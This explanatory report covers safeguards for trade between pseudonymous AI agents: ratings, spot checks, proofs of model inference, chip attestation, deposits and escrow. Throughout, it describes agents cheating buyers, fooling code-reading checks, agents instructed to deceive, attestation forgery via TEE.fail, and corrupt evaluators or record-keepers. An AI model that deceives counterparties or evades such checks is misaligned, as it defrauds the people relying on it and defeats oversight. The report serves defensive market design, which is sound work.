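A bad rating deters cheating by threatening the owner's future income, so complaints should stay on the owner's record. Praise should stay with the agent's configuration (its combination of model, instructions, memory and tools), because it helps predict how well the agent will do the next job only while that configuration stays the same.

Hu and colleagues propose using cryptography to tie each agent's name to its configuration. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. But an agent's memory may change after every job, so under a strict version of this rule it would never build up a reputation. A market would have to decide which changes matter. A new model or new instructions probably do, while a note about a customer's preferred file format doesn't.

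A full reset would also help cheats, because an owner with a bad record could change one sentence of the instructions and start again under the same name. Removing the praise but keeping the complaints after a major change is safer. Owners could still hide a change unless they had to prove which model was running.

Records of how models behave could help honest newcomers. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a buyer that can verify a new agent's model could learn something about the agent from the conduct of others that run the same model. The same overlap makes it less useful to spread purchases across several sellers. If ten sellers rely on one hosted model, a bad update could affect all ten on the same day.

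A good record in one kind of work may be a weak predictor of how an agent will do in another. Ten thousand correct price quotes, for example, don't show that an agent can write a good program. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a single identity that binds together the responsible user, the agent's code and its account, with separate scores for each topic. They warn that a cheat can otherwise earn trust in one field and abuse it in another.

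### When a record should expire

An agent's overall rating can stay high after its behavior gets worse. Suppose an agent cheats on 0.8% of its first 200 jobs, then its owner switches models and it cheats on 62.8% of the next 20. If buyers report every case of cheating, 94% of all its ratings are still positive, but only about 37% of the latest ten are. Buyers that can't tell when the software changed should therefore give recent work more weight.

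Counting only the latest ratings also lets sellers erase bad ones. In Karten and colleagues' market, a seller's score covered its last ten votes, so ten good votes removed any trace of earlier fraud. On Base, a seller could buy from itself ten times and post ten ratings for about 20 cents in fees. Pei showed that the ability to erase bad ratings can destroy cooperation. To prevent such erasure, a market can keep complaints for a fixed time, however many new ratings arrive, and give more weight to ratings from larger purchases.

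Under the honesty condition, a complaint must stay visible long enough for the seller's expected loss of business to match what it gained by cheating. For the data seller that took $3,600 with invented prices, the earlier minimum of 12.5 hours still applies if buyers detect every fraud and treat the seller as a newcomer while the complaint is visible. If they detect only half, the minimum is 25 hours. A seller that can keep trading under another good name loses less during that time, so complaints must stay visible longer or apply to all of the owner's names.

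## Checking the work or the program instead of the partner

A buyer that can check what it receives has less need of the seller's record. If the buyer can confirm the answer to a puzzle before paying for it, it doesn't matter whether the seller is established, new, or a cheat that has changed its name many times. It also doesn't matter if the seller switched to a different model yesterday, because the buyer is judging only the work.

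### Which results are cheap to check

The table runs from the work that is easiest to check to the work that is hardest.

| Way of checking | Example | Cost of checking | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or signature | A mathematical proof, or prices signed by an exchange | Tiny | A correct answer to the wrong question |
| Tests | A computer program | Low once somebody has written the tests | Faults outside the tests |
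| Spot checks | A stream of market prices | A fraction of a full check | Most individual errors |
| Re-running the work | An answer from a known AI model | Often close to the cost of the work | Small differences between machines |
| Judgement | Research or design | Sometimes more than the work itself | The judge's own mistakes |

Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest case. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, had language-model agents write most of about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The researchers didn't have to trust the agents, because Lean rejects any invalid step. They wrote the definitions and theorem statements themselves, because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem states what was intended.

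Tests on the $400 program give weaker assurance, because the program can pass all of them and still contain code that sends the client's files to a stranger. The client should therefore run it where it can't reach anything valuable. Hu and Rong treat such technical limits as a separate basis for trust, because the limits contain the damage whatever the seller intended.

Checking a language model's answer by re-running the model is hard because the same model can give different answers on different set-ups. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that computers round long sums differently depending on the order of the steps. One changed word then changes everything after it. *TOPLOC* describes a method that tolerates these differences. The seller stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and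 the checker compares it with its own run. In tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and checking took less time than producing the answer. But Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the checker needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the random seed. A company that sells access to a private model won't hand those over.

### How often to check

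A buyer can check a random sample of a seller's work and penalise any fakes it finds. Let c be the share of items it checks, s the amount the seller saves by faking one item, and P the penalty that somebody can actually collect. A seller that fakes an item keeps the saving with probability 1 − c. With probability c the buyer catches it, and the seller has to do the work after all and pay P. Faking doesn't pay when

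c × P ≥ (1 − c) × s

This is the honesty condition again, with c as the chance of detection. If caught, the cheat loses both the penalty P and the saving s, for a total of P + s.

Suppose a data seller spends 0.8 cents to obtain a genuine price and nothing to invent one. If the buyer checks one call in 100, the penalty has to be at least 0.99 × 0.8 / 0.01 = 79.2 cents. If it checks one in ten, 7.2 cents is enough. But if each check costs five cents, because the buyer has to get the same price from an expensive source it trusts, checking one call in 100 adds 5% to the cost of the data, while checking one in ten adds 50%. It is cheaper to check rarely and require a larger deposit.

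If the only penalty is a bad mark against a free name, P is zero, and the rule holds only when the buyer checks every call. A seller can fake every call and take a new name when the buyer catches it. If the buyer checks one call in 100, the seller passes off 99 fakes on average before it is caught, saving 79.2 cents under each name. A new name therefore has to cost at least 79.2 cents, or the market has to hold that much as a deposit for each name. Slow checks raise this minimum. If the buyer makes 100 calls a second and a check takes ten seconds, the seller can fake another 1,000 calls before the result arrives, saving another $8.

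The seller also must not know which items the buyer will check until all the work is finished. Otherwise, the seller can do those items properly and fake the rest.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A seller of model answers can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises. A buyer can detect this with a cryptographic proof, without needing a copy of the model. The seller publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produce that answer from the buyer's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without knowing who made it.

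Solberg's system, Sable, does this for models with about 32 billion parameters. On one graphics chip, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that size. The proof is about 140 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg says Sable's proving is 40 to 64 times as fast, per parameter and token, as that of zkLLM, an earlier system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's proving time as 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds, because the seller reveals only the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step.

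Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, which differs slightly from the model people normally run. On one collection of text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. The proofs also leak a little information about the weights. Someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could recover a private model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

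Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, however, a proof under the default settings covers only one token of the answer, and if the seller cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply.

Song's system spot-checks the calculation the seller actually ran, so it needs no whole-number version of it. The seller commits to a record of the entire computation, and that commitment determines which parts the seller must prove. A seller that fakes half the work has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each check. It could keep altering the record until the selection missed the fakes, so the system draws 105 samples from each of three pools. The chance of passing 105 checks is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, and 2⁶⁴ attempts would raise it only to about 1 in 2⁴¹.

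These settings also let a seller fake just under half the work on every answer and always pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is still slow. In Song's tests, a proof with only 153 samples took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

At these prices, proofs make no sense for one-cent data calls. If the agent that writes the $400 program uses 10 million tokens in requests of 4,096 tokens each, Sable's proofs would cost about $156, nearly eight times the seller's profit, and the client would learn more by testing the program. Proofs are more useful when the model's answer is the product and the buyer can't judge it. Even then, proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment", as Hu and Rong put it, so an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful instruction.

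### Chips that report which program they run

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The chip can then attest, meaning sign a statement about, which program is running there:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's hash.
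3. The buyer sends a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

Attestation adds far less work than a cryptographic proof because the chip runs the program directly and doesn't prove each calculation. But the seller needs suitable hardware. Song notes that the method depends on particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

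Instead of trusting the seller, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, keys and firmware, and trust that the chip doesn't leak secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. Hu and Rong add the risk that somebody tampers with the hardware before delivery. The risk of tampering is especially high with a pseudonymous seller, which may own the machine and have months of private access to it. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered keys that let them forge attestations. With one such key, a cheat could use any number of names and lie about which program each was running until the manufacturer revoked the key.

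Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the program there sends its questions to a model hosted elsewhere, the signature doesn't show which model answers.

### Agents that read each other's programs

If an agent knows which program its partner runs, it can read the program and decide whether to cooperate. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004. In his model, each agent's owner submits a program that reads the other owner's program and then makes a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could earn more by submitting a different one.

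Suppose each owner can submit one of three programs. One always cooperates, one always cheats, and Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the row program earns:

| | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Cheat | Against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always Cheat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
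| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An owner facing CliqueBot does best to submit CliqueBot too, which earns 1 instead of 0 or −1. Both programs then cooperate, even if they meet only once and have no history or lasting names, because an owner can't make its program cheat without changing the text that the other program reads. But two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so the owners still have to settle on the better outcome.

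CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the other program makes it cheat. Later researchers designed DupocBot, which searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise, so no program can exploit it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof of cooperation would make both programs cooperate, so such a proof exists.

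These programs are a few lines long. A language model consists of billions of numbers, with no readable rule about when to cheat, and Duclaux and colleagues say the theory needs much more work before it applies to such models. Comparing hashes, as CliqueBot would, helps only when both agents use the same model with the same instructions and memory. Even ordinary code is hard to analyse when its author may be hostile. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Attempts at analysis went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

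Programs can sometimes cooperate without a perfect view of each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight programs that received only partial information about their partners. When each program required 80% confidence before cooperating, all of them cheated as long as the information removed 47% or less of the uncertainty about the partner. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it.

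The theory fails when an agent acts outside the program it shows. A seller might publish CliqueBot and run something else, or keep a copy of the wallet's key and take the money manually. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their behaviour without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both cheat. Testing an agent with sample questions doesn't solve this, because it can behave well on the samples and differently on everything else. Attestation could tie the published program to the one that runs, if the program also has sole control of the money and the chip is sound.

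### Tests with language models

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played one-off games similar to the prisoner's dilemma without any such arrangement, and all of them cheated throughout. They cooperated more when play was repeated, but the improvement was much smaller when partners kept changing. They cooperated most when they could sign binding contracts that set payments based on what each side did, or hand their decisions to a mediator. The mediator followed a rule that everyone could read in advance, so the agents had to understand one shared program instead of each other's.

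A language model can also read a partner's code, acting as what *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls an approximate interpreter. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well models do this. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled every name. Newer models may well do better.

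Even 88% accuracy could be enough for cooperative programs to earn more than cheating ones. Suppose an agent judges both kinds equally well and cooperates with those it thinks are cooperative. In the game above, a cooperative program would earn 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 on average, and a cheating one would earn 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a reader. A cheat could test many versions of its code on the same model, and it would earn more than a cooperative program if it fooled the model more than 38% of the time.

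Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code meant mainly to mislead their opponents, but they gained only moderately from cooperative ones. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round. In later rounds, the agents responded mainly to how the opponent had played, so those rounds are weaker evidence about strangers who meet once.

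Glass replaced code with short written strategies. One player receives a sum of money and either shares it equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and makes the choice by applying the first player's. Among nine strategies, the winner was Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping came last. Two other models each agreed with the original on at least 96% of the 81 decisions. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and keeping both fit their rule, and the model chose sharing. Because the model made every decision, the players could not depart from their strategies, but an agent with its own wallet could publish Mirror and keep the money.

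### What exists and what is planned

In ERC-8004's planned validation registry, a validator would check an agent's work and record a verdict of 0 or 1. It could repeat the work with its own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on a chip's attestation. The standard leaves the method open so that buyers can demand stronger checks for larger deals. Like an escrow evaluator, a validator could be another pseudonym of the seller. By mid-May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had found no working copy of the registry on any of the three blockchains they studied. Registered names have multiplied since then, reaching 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September, according to Shen and colleagues.

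The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is putting nearly £50 million into the wider problem. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* sets out three tracks: open-source tools that help agents coordinate securely, fundamental research, and an Arena for testing both. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists grants of £100,000 to £3 million per team for tools and research. An update to ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* removed AI game theory as a core pillar of the research and added the foundations of "generative security".

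The Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run small businesses that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful businesses, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA expects it to go live in early 2027.

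## Choosing a combination and testing it against attack

Most deals between strangers need two or three safeguards, each covering a weakness in another. Four questions help an agent's owner choose these safeguards, and the order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. How much is exposed? This includes any data, passwords or systems the counterparty can reach, as well as the price.
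2. Can the buyer check the result, and how soon? A cheap check before payment may be all the buyer needs. A check after payment limits the loss to what the buyer spends before the result comes in.
3. Will the two parties deal again? If so, the seller's future profit may already be enough to keep it honest.
4. Is there a neutral holder? This means somebody who can hold a payment or deposit and would lose more than they gained by stealing it. If there is none and the other answers leave a gap, the buyer should make the deal smaller or decline it.

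Agents are bad at judging whether a counterparty is honest, so none of the questions relies on that judgment. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games. Among skilled human players, the two sides win about equally often.

### The one-cent data calls

The buyer spends a dollar a second on prices. Every ten seconds, it checks one randomly chosen price against a source it trusts. Each check costs five cents, which adds 0.5% to the buyer's costs. The buyer stops buying at the first false price it finds, so a seller that invents every price collects $10. Inventing only a tenth of the prices is no more profitable, because the seller would sell false prices at a tenth of the rate but last ten times as long on average.

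Repeat business is enough to keep a genuine seller honest. The seller pays 0.8 cents for each price, so faking prices for ten seconds saves it $8, which it could earn honestly from the same buyer in 40 seconds. A fraudulent seller that has no data and can create new names for free has no repeat business to lose, so the buyer should also require a deposit. Suppose the seller signs its prices, and a program can prove fraud four times in five by comparing them with the exchange's signed records. A fraudulent seller would then lose an average of $12 from a $15 deposit, more than the $10 it takes from the buyer. The deposit would cost an honest seller 75 cents a year in interest.

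One deposit can cover millions of calls, whereas the escrow fee on each call would exceed the call's price. Ratings cost too little to forge to protect the buyer here. A ranking based on payments can help the buyer find sellers, but in Anduin's test an attacker got into the top 25 for less than this buyer spends in ten minutes. A legal name adds little because nobody will sue over $10.

If nobody neutral can hold the deposit, the buyer can limit its total spending on untested sellers to $100 a day, about 0.1% of its budget. This caps the buyer's loss but leaves fraud profitable.

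### The $400 software job

The client should run the program where it can't reach anything valuable, which keeps the exposure close to $400. The client should also write automatic tests before the work starts. Tests that reject any program costing less than $280 to write cut the saving from sloppy work to $100. If a judge seizes the deposit after 80% of sloppy jobs and 5% of good ones, a deposit of $150 is then enough.

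| | Good work | Sloppy work that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $400.00 | $400.00 |
| Cost of the work | −$380.00 | −$280.00 |
| Average loss of deposit | −$7.50 | −$120.00 |
| Evaluator and transaction fees | −$1.69 | −$1.69 |
| Seller's profit | $10.81 | −$1.69 |

The client puts the $400 in escrow, and an evaluator releases it if the program passes. Some tests should stay hidden until delivery so the seller can't write a program that only passes the tests. The client publishes a hash of the hidden tests at the start so it can't change them later, and the evaluator confirms that the hidden tests are fair.

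The deposit stays locked for another month while the client uses the program, which costs the seller about 62 cents in interest. A small charge for complaints discourages frivolous ones. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market where a buyer pays a fixed fee to challenge a seller's description. If the description was false, the buyer receives the seller's forfeited money minus the fee.

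Other arrangements are too expensive or create the wrong incentives. Cryptographic proofs would cost more than the seller earns, and deposits that stay locked until both sides sign let one side extort the other by refusing to sign. The threat of losing future profit doesn't deter a seller that can easily replace its name. Knowing the seller's legal name helps little when a lawsuit would cost more than $400.

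### The $50,000 purchase

The buyer and seller of the servers won't deal again, and the seller's name is worth only $12,000 more than a new one. The buyer therefore pays through a neutral party, a licensed escrow company, which releases the money when an inspection firm confirms that the right servers have arrived and work. If each firm charges $500 and the process takes two weeks, the total cost is $1,096, including $96 in interest, or 2.2% of the price.

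The escrow company's future business must be worth more to it than the money it holds. If it charges a 1% commission and has a 0.2% chance of closing each week, its future commissions are worth five weeks of sales, so it can safely hold two weeks of sales while goods are in transit. A new escrow wallet with no other customers has almost no future business to lose.

Few small sellers could afford a deposit large enough to deter fraud on this scale. Splitting the order would multiply the inspections, and the seller could steal more than it would lose from a ban, even one it couldn't evade.

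Inspection can't show whether the servers are stolen. If the police seize them six months later, the escrow company will already have paid the seller, so the buyer should also verify the seller's legal identity before the deal.

### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Whitewashing | Sybil attack | Exit scam | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Removes the gain from non-delivery | Fails if the attacker controls the evaluator | Stops sellers but not the holder | Fees and delayed payment |
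| Ratings | Fail if newcomers get good terms | Fail if fake ratings are cheap | Fail if prepaid orders exceed the name's value | A slow start |
| Entry fee | Works if it exceeds the gain per name | Works on the same condition | No effect | The fee, which excludes poorer sellers |
| Deposit | Works if large enough for the chance of proof | Works if it grows with open orders | Works while the deposit is locked | Interest and wrongful forfeits |
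| Limits on newcomers | Reduce the gain per name | Fail without a limit on all newcomers together | No effect on veterans | Lost trade |
| Payment networks | Give new names no score | Limit what fakes gain if known sellers are honest | No effect | Exclusion of unconnected sellers |
| One credential per person | Works unless people rent theirs out | Works on the same condition | Only the threat of a lasting ban | Privacy risks and exclusion |
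| Tests and spot checks | Limit the gain per name | Limit the gain per name | Limit the loss between checks | The cost of checking |
| Known legal owner | Works unless the owner is a front | Works on the same condition | Allows a lawsuit | Lost privacy and paperwork |

To guard against a trusted seller that has decided to leave, a combination needs escrow, a locked deposit, frequent checks or an owner the buyer can sue.

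### How two published frameworks choose

Hu and Rong compare six bases for trusting an agent:

- Brief: a credential that somebody else has signed.
- Claim: the agent's description of itself.
- Proof: cryptographic evidence or a chip's attestation.
- Stake: a deposit.
- Reputation: ratings and past conduct.
- Constraint: technical limits on what the agent can do.

They then sort tasks into four tiers by potential harm. Claims, credentials and limited access are enough for reading public information. Small, reversible payments also require small deposits and a minimum reputation. Tasks with serious consequences require proofs, attestations or agreement among several validators, plus a deposit or insurance based on the worst possible loss. Critical tasks add human approval and backup systems. Pseudonyms are acceptable in the low tiers, but in the high tiers victims must be able to seek compensation.

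Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "graduated authority", in which agents that have earned little trust face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations work with little intervention. The safeguards also depend on 11 features of the task, including how easily somebody can check the result and undo it. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the system can pass the work to another agent. If it fails at a critical task that can't be undone, the system stops or calls a person. A job counts as successful unless the client challenges it by a deadline and posts a bond equal to the seller's.

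Both frameworks add safeguards as the possible harm grows, give agents no more access than they need, and combine deposits with checks. Tomašev and colleagues let a good reputation reduce oversight, whereas Hu and Rong would use it to rank sellers or decide on extra checks, but never to waive core protections.

The model by Gatta and colleagues supports the more cautious view. In its baseline, an agent earns 6% of the money it handles and could steal 70%. If the agent has no deposit, its record changes slowly, and it values the next period at less than about 91% of the current one, a better record makes stealing more tempting. This is because its expected fees on each extra dollar of business are worth less than the 70 cents it could steal.

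Hu and Rong's rule of basing deposits on the worst possible loss also needs a correction for cheats who escape detection.

Neither framework comes with a test of whether it reduces fraud, but Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a related scheme in *Quantifying Trust*. They recommend escrow when only the agent's fee is at stake. When the agent must handle the client's money, for example to exchange currency, the scheme adds optional insurance and may require collateral from the agent.

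The simulation covered 5,000 jobs of the second kind, with an average failure rate of 15%. When premiums covered only expected claims, the scheme cut clients' losses by 61%, but the insurer became insolvent. Doubling the premiums kept the insurer solvent, but far fewer clients bought cover, so the scheme cut losses by only 24%. The failures were random, and no agent chose to cheat or change its name, so the results provide little evidence about whitewashing.

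### Pricing the cheapest attack

An owner can test a combination by working out how someone could rob it and what the attack would cost, counting every name, deposit, rating, real purchase and bribe it requires. If the cheapest attack would cost less than the attacker would gain, the owner has to change the design. Reid and colleagues also recommend having testers play a hostile counterparty, which may reveal attacks the owner missed.

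The three designs pass the first test, in which the attacker has one new name. The fake data seller loses $2 on average, the sloppy programmer loses $1.69, and the server seller gets nothing unless the goods pass inspection.

An attacker posing as a thousand data sellers would take $10,000 but forfeit $12,000 in deposits. The attacker would do better to use the fake identities as evaluators, or to invent an escrow company with hundreds of satisfied customers. The server buyer should therefore choose its escrow company from a regulator's register and never follow a link from the seller. A long payment history is also weak evidence. Ling and colleagues point out that x402 payments cost almost nothing to fabricate, because the facilitator covers the blockchain fee.

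A name with a long record gives an attacker no advantage as long as the safeguards stay the same. But suppose the data buyer rewards a year of good service by checking only once a minute. The seller can then take $60 and lose an average of $12 from its deposit. Someone who bought the name to exploit it would make $48 from each buyer, or $48,000 from 1,000 buyers. To prevent this, the buyer can keep checking every ten seconds or require a deposit of more than $75. The same danger arises if clients stop using escrow once they trust a programmer.

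The weak point in the data deal is the source the buyer uses to check the seller's data. If the seller secretly controls that source, no check fails, and the buyer pays $86,400 a day for invented prices. Choosing at random between two independent sources for each check costs no more if both charge the same. If one is corrupt, the buyer loses $20 on average before the other exposes the fraud. The original design fails this test because the seller expects to forfeit only $12. Raising the deposit to $30 fixes this by increasing the expected forfeit to $24.

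In the software deal, a corrupt evaluator could approve an empty file and hand the seller $400. *SoK*, the survey of agents' economic infrastructure, gives a rule for how large a bond each evaluator needs:

b > g / (t × q)

Here g is the gain from a false approval, t is the number of approvals needed to release the money, and q is the chance that an evaluator who approves falsely loses its bond. If q is one half, a single evaluator needs a bond of more than $800. If three evaluators must approve, each needs a bond of more than $267. The rule holds even if the attacker owns all the evaluators, because the attacker then forfeits its own bonds.

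A single evaluator with a $900 bond would give up about 87 cents in interest over a week, less than its $1.60 fee. If the market uses a panel of AI evaluators instead, they should vote without conferring. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive, hostile agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The server seller could offer the inspector almost $50,000. If 80% of false reports are discovered, the inspector must have more than $62,500 to lose for the bribe to be unprofitable. A firm that makes $2,000 a week and expects to stay in business for two years has $208,000 at stake. A part-time inspector who expects $12,000 in future profit would gain by accepting the bribe.

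Whoever keeps the records can also be corrupt. In a simulation reported in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a dishonest host erased crimes that agents had reported, and the agents did not reliably notice. Each organisation should therefore keep and check its own copy of a shared, signed record.

### Signs that the safeguards are failing

A design that passes these tests can fail later as trade grows or people change their methods. An operator should look into any of these signs:

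- A seller's undelivered prepaid orders are worth more than its deposit and good name together, especially if it has just cut its prices.
- Withdrawals slow down, or the holder suddenly changes its escrow rules.
- Spot checks stop finding any errors. The operator can submit a price it knows to be false to see whether the check still works.
- An evaluator approves almost everything, or keeps receiving jobs from the same seller.
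- Payments or ratings increase, but most come from wallets with the same source of funds.
- A name changes hands or switches to a new model shortly before asking for larger orders.
- Complaints fall while refunds do not. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, offenders committed further crimes against agents that had reported them, so reporting may have become too costly.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest cutting off an agent's access automatically if its reputation drops suddenly. A rival could abuse this rule by forging a few bad ratings. It is safer to respond when an agent fails the operator's own checks, and to set fixed limits on how fast any agent can spend.

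### Deals that need a known owner

Some deals can cause more harm than any escrow or deposit would cover, or harm that is discovered only after the seller has been paid. Suppose the agent writing the $400 program needs the password to the client's customer database. A leak could cost the client $1 million, but the escrow would hold only $400. Hua and colleagues note that when an agent gets access to code, credentials or data, the client may be unable to put a limit on the possible loss in advance.

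The client should first try to remove the exposure, for example by giving the agent invented customer records. If the work requires real records, the client should hire only an agent whose owner it has identified. The same applies to goods that may be stolen, software whose faults could stay hidden for years, and any work that could injure people outside the deal.

The named owner may be a front, so the client also needs to know that this owner has assets or insurance to cover the loss and that a court can enforce a judgment against them. If the client can't confirm both, it should turn the deal down, however good the agent's record is.
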